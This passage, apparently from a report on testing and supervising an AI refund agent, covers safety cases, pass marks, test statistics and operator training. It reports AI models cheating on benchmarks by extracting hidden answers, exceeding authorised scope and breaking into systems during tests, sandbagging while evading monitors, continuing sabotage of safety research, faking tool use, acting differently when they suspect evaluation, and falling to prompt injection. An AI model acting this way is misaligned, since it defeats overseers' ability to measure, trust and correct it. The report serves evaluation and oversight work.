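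For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it will cause no more than ten serious errors a week. Supporting claims would be that it can send refunds only to the original card, that it rarely opens the wrong order, and that staff can cancel a refund until the next morning. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can challenge each separately. For instance, the overnight delay prevents errors only if someone checks the queued refunds before they go out.

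The argument also has to change as a system becomes more capable. Anthropic suggests that a developer trying to show that a model won't carry out catastrophic sabotage might at first rely mainly on the limits of the model's abilities. Later the developer would need monitoring, restrictions on the model's access and evidence about its tendencies. If AI systems eventually do much of the research behind the assessment, reviewers will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

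In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before its frontier training runs continue. This would be demanding because a model changes as it trains, so an argument that holds at one point may be out of date weeks later. The company would have to decide beforehand how much progress triggers a new review. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had also described different protections for each stage of a model's life: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release.

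A safety case can deal with combinations of faults that a checklist would miss. But somebody still has to decide whether its argument is good enough, and the people who wrote it usually want it approved. Anthropic recognises that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment, and says third parties should ideally judge whether the arguments are adequate.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

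OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, soon after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was shelving the release. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead in November.

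An agent can be very good at its task and still act outside its scope. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to do well on a test. A customer might not notice this fault in a short trial, because the agent would finish the work it was given. It therefore makes sense to test for it separately and to stop the release if the result is bad, however well the agent does otherwise.

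OpenAI cancelled a planned launch in a competitive market, which is better evidence that its safety tests matter than any wording in a framework. But outsiders can't tell from the cancellation whether OpenAI had fixed the pass mark in advance or decided after seeing the results, or how many earlier models narrowly passed. Similarly, customers can't tell from the new version number of GPT-6.2 whether the released model met the standard that its predecessor missed. To check this, an outsider would need the criterion, its original date and both models' results on comparable tests.

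### Fuel loading at Vogtle

Nuclear power in the United States has checkable criteria of this kind. A combined licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers both the construction and operation of a reactor, and lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with an acceptance criterion. For example, the builder must pressure-test certain components and show that they meet an engineering code. The operator may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has met all the criteria.

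The NRC issued the licence for Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, in February 2012. On 3 August 2022, it found that the plant had met the criteria. The operator, Southern Nuclear, began loading fuel that October, and the reactor entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023. The project ran years late and far over budget, so there was plenty of pressure to finish. The company obtained changes to its licence during construction, but it had to ask the NRC for them.

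An AI developer could copy the published list and the independent decision, but the tests would be harder to copy. A reactor's design is fixed apart from approved changes, and engineers have decades of experience of how pipes, pumps and valves fail. Unlike a reactor's parts, a model may recognise a test and act differently. The supplier of an agent can also replace the underlying model in an afternoon, after which the old results may no longer apply. The agent should therefore go through its gates again after a change of model, as it does after a new permission.

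### Three criteria for the refund agent

The retailer could write one criterion for each of its gates as follows.

| | Reading | Drafting | Paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | The supplier keeps customer data without permission | An operator sends a wrong refund or a private detail that the agent drafted | The agent makes a serious error on its own |
| Measure | Invented records left on the supplier's systems 30 days after a deletion request | Share of planted serious errors that operators stop in practice sessions | Serious errors per case, in cases new to the agent |
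| Pass mark | None | At least half | At most one in 1,000 |
| Margin | The search includes backups and logs | The lower end of the 95% interval is at least one half | The upper end of the 95% interval is at most one in 1,000 |
| Who signs | Data protection officer | Head of quality control | Head of fraud prevention |
| If inconclusive | The agent sees only invented records | Staff keep handling refunds by hand, with more practice and one retest | The agent stays at drafting, with one retest on new cases |

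The finance director would be a poor choice to approve letting the agent make payments, because the director has an incentive to say yes: approval would free 40 people for other work. The head of fraud prevention would be a better choice, because they gain much less from approval and will have to deal with the consequences if it is a mistake.

Suppose that, before the drafting gate opens, the 50 operators each review ten planted errors among ordinary cases and together stop 270 of the 500, or 54%. That rate alone would look like a pass, but the 95% interval runs from about 49.6% to 58%, so the result is inconclusive. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because ten answers from the same operator are not independent. Under the rule in the table, the operators practise more and take one retest with new errors, while the staff continue to handle refunds by hand.

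## Testing the agent before release and reading the results

To pass the paying gate, the refund agent may make at most one serious error in 1,000 cases, and the retailer can estimate the agent's error rate only by testing. It makes sense to start with cheap tests that can't hurt anyone, and to bring the agent closer to real customers as it passes them. Every test misses some kinds of error, so the retailer has to know which kinds each one can find.

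### From recorded cases to a trial beside staff

The retailer can test the agent on thousands of finished refund cases. These come from real customers, including people who forget their order number or complain about two parcels in one message. Staff have already decided them, so software can flag every case where the agent decides differently. But a recorded customer can't answer new questions, so if the agent asks for a photo of the damage and the employee never did, the replay has to stop there.

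In a simulated environment, the agent can carry a case through to the end. Testers build a copy of the order and payment systems, fill it with invented customers, and afterwards check where the money went. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that testers should also examine the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool use and the results. Many failures appear only there. For example, an agent may pay the right customer after opening three strangers' accounts by mistake.

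A simulation contains only the difficulties its builders thought of. If the simulated payment system never freezes, testers won't discover that the agent pays twice when the real system freezes. To make simulations more realistic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had an AI model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions recorded from OpenAI's staff. Another model then tried to distinguish the real ending of a session from a simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only network services.

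The next tests use adversarial inputs, messages that testers write to trick the agent. A test message might claim that a customer's bank details have changed, or hide an instruction to the agent in an attached receipt. Security researchers call such hidden instructions prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

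Models differ widely in how well they resist this. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan tried 15 attacks on each of several models. It put the chance of compromise at 94.3% for one of Nvidia's models and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even 2.3% is high for an agent that anybody can write to, because if each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, a person who sent 100 messages would have about a 90% chance of getting through at least once. Testers also can't prove that no attack will work beyond the ones they found. The retailer should leave these cases out of its estimate of the ordinary error rate, because most customers aren't attacking the agent.

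Long tasks need separate tests because an early mistake may do no visible harm until much later. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing software problems often take more than 40 steps. One long test for the refund agent could simulate a customer who writes back six times in a fortnight. Another could run a whole day's cases in one session to check whether one customer's address appears in a reply to another. The retailer will probably have time for only a few dozen such tests, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones.

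Finally, the agent can run beside staff. It receives each new case when an employee does and records what it would do, but it has no permission to pay or write to anyone, so it only needs to have passed the reading gate. At 10,000 cases a week, the retailer would collect 3,000 in about a day and a half. Software can compare the payees, but a person still has to read the drafted replies for private details. When the agent and the employee disagree, the employee may be wrong. Staff make ten serious errors a week, so they would make about three in those 3,000 cases.

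Unlike a test on recordings, this trial uses current customers and problems. But it doesn't show how customers react to the agent's letters, or whether operators will notice the agent's mistakes once it handles most cases alone. Some faults will therefore appear only after release.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent gets through 3,000 new cases without a serious error. This doesn't mean that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is *r* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5%:

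(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a test of *n* runs would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If the retailer tests 3,000 cases and finds no serious errors, the agent's rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in 1,000. At full use, that would mean ten a week if operators caught none, which just meets the criterion for the paying gate. To show that the agent makes no more than one a week, the retailer would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error, or three weeks of its entire caseload. Checking them all by hand would occupy all 50 staff for three weeks.

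The rule gives a one-sided upper limit, so the whole 5% risk is that the true failure rate is above it. A two-sided 95% interval splits that risk into 2.5% at each end, which raises the 3 to about 3.7 and the number of clean cases needed to about 3,700. Before testing, the retailer should write down which of the two it will use.

A good agent can also fail a test of this size. Suppose its true rate of serious errors is one in 5,000, a fifth of the retailer's limit. The chance of 3,000 clean cases is then 0.9998^3,000, or about 55%, so the agent would make at least one serious error in nearly half of such tests. The retailer could allow for bad luck by using a larger test and accepting an error or two.

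| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed to show at most 1 in 1,000 | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |

In each row, an agent that makes exactly one error in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of passing. The retailer has to choose the row before it starts testing. Its existing rule, a clean test of 3,000 cases with one retest on new cases, would pass the good agent about 80% of the time and the borderline agent about 10% of the time. A single test of 4,750 cases would pass the good agent slightly less often and the borderline agent half as often.

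Two mistakes can make a clean result look better than it is. The first is counting 300 cases run ten times each as 3,000 independent cases; the repeats measure how consistent the agent is. The second is assuming that the checkers caught every error. If they notice only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to two in 1,000, or 20 a week.

### Test cases unlike real use

The rule of three also applies only to cases like those in the test, however large the sample. A sample of refunds from May contains no Christmas returns, and testers who invent their own cases will probably write clearer messages than customers do.

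Williams and colleagues measured how misleading an unrepresentative test can be. They took conversations from an earlier model's users, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

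For misbehaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's established collection of difficult prompts, which had previously led models to misbehave, predicted it correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance. Such prompts are still useful for finding out what a model does under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

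The replays badly underestimated one kind of misbehaviour. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They blame this mostly on differences between the replay set-up and the real product. If the retailer's test underestimated serious errors by as much, an estimated ten a week would turn out to be about 210. For GPT-5.4, replaying also did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, and a retailer with its first agent has no old rate to use.

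### Evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests are often easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests and 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions made the tests recognisable. Replayed conversations were labelled as tests at a rate close to that of real ones.

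Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which includes hazardous tasks with simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected an evaluation and 39% of the others, but those episodes may have differed in other ways. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested the effect more directly by adding one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

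OpenAI found the opposite pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones.

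The study suggests that the models' guesses about the test's purpose mattered more than their noticing that it was a test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test to real cases only approximately.

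A developer therefore can't correct a safety score by subtracting a standard allowance for evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on 37 models with public weights. In these experiments, a model's ability to detect a test varied independently of how much detection changed its behaviour, so no single awareness score is a reliable guide to safety in use.

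Anthropic has tried to measure the effect by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reading of the model's internal states linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company said little about whether awareness made those choices better or worse. The complaint seems fair, because without that information a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better than it is.

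The retailer can at least avoid giving the agent obvious clues that it is in a simulation, such as invented customers named Test 1 to Test 500. It can also compare the agent's results in the simulation with its results when working beside staff. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the simulation, whatever the cause.

### Weak attempts to draw out abilities

Testers can underestimate an agent if they prompt it poorly. In tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, AISI showed several models pairs of sessions, one from real use and the other a synthetic copy, and asked which was real. Opus 5 chose correctly 95% of the time and the older Opus 4.7 72% of the time. Every model scored higher than in earlier tests, which AISI attributes to better prompts. The earlier tests had therefore underestimated the older models.

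A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags of its own accord, but it does mean that when monitors detect no sandbagging, that is weak evidence that a model did its best.

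The practical danger for a retailer is testing too little. If a tester asks the agent once to get into another customer's account and the agent doesn't do it, the retailer knows only that this one request failed. The tester should try different wording, give the agent several attempts and let it use every tool it will have after release.

### Scores that reward cheating

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

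Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore reported three readings from the same tests.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
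| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Each of these ways of handling cheating skews the result. Counting it as failure gives Sol no credit for tasks it could have done honestly, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Excluding it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

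How much a tester needs to worry about cheating depends on the model. In Gray Swan's scenarios, UA.News reports, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The refund agent could cheat without breaking into anything. If the retailer scored it on the share of customers who don't complain, it could score well by paying everyone who asked. The retailer should instead check which accounts received the money, and keep the correct answers where the agent can't read them.

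### How much time and access testers get

Outside testers depend on the developer for both. In April 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* in the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months previously. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, including by automating tests. Automation helps replay thousands of cases overnight, but a person looking for a new way to attack an agent still needs time to learn how it works.

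By 2026 outside evaluators could get quite deep access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without its usual guardrails), the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about incidents from internal use. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that depended on confidential information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

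AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 5 with full access to its reasoning and without the external filters that screen customers' requests. In one test, AISI placed the model partway through a session in which it had already begun to sabotage safety research. It continued the sabotage in two of 1,482 samples, or about 0.13%. If those samples were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about 0.4%. AISI warns that every model it tested could tell its evaluations from real use when asked, so AISI can't be confident that this behaviour is representative.

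The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests advanced models, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the center had found two security flaws in the product after its release. An attacker who combined these flaws with a hijacking of the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. Testing the underlying model alone would have missed this attack, because part of the fault was in the software around the model.

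Testers may also receive a different version from the one customers get. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is more likely to overstate the released model's dangerous abilities than to understate them. The results are less useful for judging how the released model tends to behave, since further training may have changed that.

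### What developers publish about their agents

Most buyers get far less information than METR or AISI do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. Only four had a system card (a published report on tests and safeguards) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23.

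These figures count only public information, so some suppliers may have tested their agents without publishing the results. The researchers invited every company to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments. Nine of the agents did have published ability scores, which suggests that some suppliers are more willing to publish results that help sales.

A system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute for testing the agent itself, because it can't cover the supplier's instructions to the agent, the agent's memory or the retailer's payment system, all of which affect what the agent does. Companies that sell agents for business use tend to offer evidence about data security instead. HubSpot, for instance, disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents but did not publish the method or the results.

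The retailer should therefore ask its supplier for the version tested, the tools the agent had, the number of cases and the full records of any failures. If the supplier refuses, the retailer can still run its own tests, but it should assume that it has no earlier test evidence to rely on.

### When more testing stops changing the decision

The retailer has good reason to wait, because it can't undo a serious error. The results above also suggest that an agent's first good score may be partly due to easy cases or lenient checkers, so the agent could easily do worse on a different kind of test.

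The retailer learns less from each additional batch of the same test, though. Going from 3,000 clean cases to 6,000 lowers the limit from ten serious errors a week to five, but adding 3,000 to the first 30,000 lowers it only from 1 to about 0.9. Meanwhile, staff continue to make ten serious errors a week. If the agent's true rate is one in 5,000, it would make two, so each extra week of testing exposes customers to eight errors that releasing the agent would have prevented. The retailer doesn't know the true rate, but it should weigh this possible harm against the risk of releasing a worse agent.

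Anthropic similarly may skip its most laborious investigations for some models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. This is reasonable, but a developer eager to launch will find it easy to believe that the next test wouldn't change anything. It should have to write down which results would have stopped the release and why it no longer expects them.

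After the agent has handled 3,000 cases without a failure, the retailer probably wouldn't learn much from another 3,000 recorded in the same month. It might still change its mind after running the agent alongside staff for a week of Christmas returns, or after someone who didn't help build the agent attacks it. Once the retailer has run both tests and can't name another affordable one whose result would prevent the release, it should stop testing and decide.

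## Training the people who will supervise the agent

Testing lets the retailer estimate *r*, the agent's rate of serious errors, but not *c*, the share of those errors that operators stop. The value of *c* depends on the 50 operators, who have never supervised an agent. The retailer has to train them and then find out whether the training worked.

### What operators must be able to do

An operator first has to notice a wrong action, such as a refund to someone whose name doesn't match the order. This is easier if the operator knows where the agent tends to fail, for example on messages about two parcels at once. The operator then has to be willing to refuse a refund that the agent has justified fluently, and has to know how to cancel it or stop the agent. The operator also has to report the error so that somebody can look for others like it.

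Operators can know all this well enough to pass a quiz at the end of a course and still fail to do it on a busy afternoon with 30 cases left. Even specialists can get stuck at the later steps, as OpenAI's staff did in September when a run failed to stop automatically.

Operators therefore need supervised practice, including practice at stopping the agent, followed by a test with a pass mark. The retailer could give each operator 60 cases, plant serious errors in ten of them, and require the operator to catch at least seven. An operator who catches 80% of such errors on average would pass about 88% of the time, and one who catches 40% would pass about 5% of the time. The retailer also has to limit how many correct refunds an operator may block, because an operator who blocked everything would catch all ten errors.

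Operators probably do better on this check than they will in real work, because one practice case in six contains an error and they know they are being watched. If the agent makes one serious error in 2,000 real cases, an operator who reviews 200 cases a week will see one about every ten weeks. To measure performance under those conditions, the retailer can occasionally add an invented case with an error to the normal queue, with the payment blocked.

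### Doctors given wrong advice

Some of the best-controlled experiments on how people check AI advice come from medicine, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial led by Goh, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

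A supervisor's main job is to cope with wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased AI, and the clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not solve the problem.

Citations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers to the same questions with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. But when the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer, they resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. They also adopted correct advice more often, 77% of the time instead of 34%, so citations seem to have made them more trusting in general. An agent that quotes the refund policy under every recommendation could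 easily make the retailer's staff more trusting too.

Some studies of pathologists are more reassuring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%).

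That second figure is low partly because the AI was wrong in only 120 of the observations. The researchers classed 12 of those 120, or one in ten, as harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The retailer should likewise divide its operators' harmful approvals by the number of agent errors. If it divided them by all cases, even operators who approved everything would look excellent.

These experiments suggest that professional knowledge alone doesn't make someone a reliable supervisor of AI. But they varied the advice that doctors received, not their training, so the retailer can't use them to estimate how much a course would help.

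### How untrained use becomes poor practice

Suppose the retailer gives staff the agent and promises to train them later. At first they work as they did before, perhaps checking the customer's message carefully but not which order the agent chose, because they used to choose the order themselves. After several hundred correct refunds, they approve the next one almost automatically. Then someone finds a way to approve 20 cases at once, and new colleagues copy it. By the time training starts, the staff are used to this routine and have little patience for a slower one.

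There is direct evidence from AI tools that old habits persist, people check less as requests pile up, and many users find ways around approval. The rest is inferred, including the claims that shortcuts spread from colleague to colleague and that late training is harder because it must first undo bad habits. Keyhole surgery and the Boeing 737 MAX are better-known cases of training that lagged behind use.

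### The Penda clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a Kenyan company with 16 clinics, offers a rare comparison of the same AI tool before and after managers actively supported staff in using it. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must open a red alert but may then overrule it.

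*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to the tool. During the first month, from 30 January 2025, these clinicians had up-front training but no active campaign to change how they worked. From 1 March to 18 April, managers and respected colleagues coached them one to one. Penda also tracked how often each of them left red alerts unresolved, and showed them how they compared with their peers.

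Independent physicians then looked for errors in a sample of the records, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool, first month | Reduction with the tool, coaching period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. The clinicians were apparently ignoring much of the advice. At the start they left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. The share later fell to 20% for clinicians who saw the alerts, while it stayed at about 40% for their colleagues.

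Part of the problem was that some clinicians were used to writing up a visit afterwards, so a warning about a prescription could arrive after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda had to coach them to write their notes during the visit. Staff had also been slow to take up an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only on request. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, they used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. By September one clinic was using it in 80.6% of consultations and another in 40.7%.

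Coaching may not account for the whole improvement, because Penda made other changes too. During the first month it repaired slow software that had delayed the alerts, and it adjusted the tool to stop requests for tests the clinics didn't offer. Clinicians also had more experience by March. Penda did not randomly choose who received coaching, and the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Up-front training appears not to have been enough at Penda, and coaching probably accounts for some of the later improvement.

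Coaching did not work for everyone. The clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end of the study. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports two deaths during the study that clinicians might have prevented by following the alerts. In one case, the clinician ignored several red alerts. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

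A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), looked for a benefit to patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports 23% fewer treatment failures (such as deaths or unresolved symptoms) with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the paper, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because these failures are rare in primary care.

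The retailer can't copy Penda's programme directly, because Penda's AI checks people's work, while the refund agent's operators have to check the AI's work. Penda's coaching taught people to act on the AI's warnings, which Penda had reviewed and found generally sound. Praising the refund agent's operators for agreeing with it would probably lower *c*. The retailer could keep the personal coaching and regular feedback, but base them on how many planted errors each operator catches and how many correct refunds they wrongly block.

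### When approval becomes routine

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

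The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, so the 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. Low stakes don't easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes were low from the start. But the people who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these results, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated checker that blocked 89% of the same commands.

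By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off approval of individual actions or told it not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval off. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented, so they seem to read more carefully when the question is worth their time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests a more favourable interpretation of these habits. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

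This is plausible for programming, where a user can often see a mistake as it develops and restore the earlier code. But the interruption rate doesn't measure whether users stopped the actions that mattered. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A refund also goes out in a moment, so no one can interrupt it unless the retailer holds it overnight.

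### Rules that require training

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the US president's office that oversees how federal agencies are run, has a training rule for those agencies. The rule is in OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), and covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

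Agencies must test such a system before they deploy it. They must also complete an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Operators need periodic training and assessment, and the training must be specific to the system they use.

The memorandum clearly requires testing and the impact assessment before deployment, but it is less explicit about when training must happen. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put all the required practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. For systems already in use, the practices could therefore be added after deployment. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes the practices required by the Biden and Trump administrations as ones that must be in place before agencies can use AI. Now that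 the deadline has passed, this is true in practice for a new high-impact system, unless an exception applies.

There are two exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Affected people must be able to opt out where possible, and the usual practices still apply "where practicable". The memorandum doesn't say how small or short a pilot must be, so an agency that wanted to delay training could arrange a pilot much more easily than a waiver.

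OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told most agencies to submit an inventory of their AI uses, including pilots and retired systems, by 22 December 2025. That was more than three months before the deadline for the safety practices, so the inventories can't show whether agencies met it. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the memorandum as enacted.

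M-25-21 doesn't cover AI inside national security systems. For autonomous weapons, it refers readers to the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The directive's 2023 version requires adequate training to be available before the military fields weapons that need senior approval. Operators and commanders have to understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions.

The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI, such as systems for screening job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Amendments in 2026 postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. From February 2025 the Act also required organisations to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, but even the original version of this rule didn't require them to check that staff were competent.

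A refund agent at a private retailer would probably fall outside the strictest parts of all these rules. The retailer could still provide training on the actual system, as M-25-21 requires, and have that training ready beforehand, as the directive requires.

### What training is worth to the retailer

Suppose the agent makes one serious error in 2,000 cases, or five a week at full use. At the drafting stage, an operator sees every case before anything goes out. If trained operators catch 80% of serious errors and untrained operators catch 40%, one error a week gets through with training and three without it. These catch rates are invented, but the retailer could replace them with results from its own planted errors.

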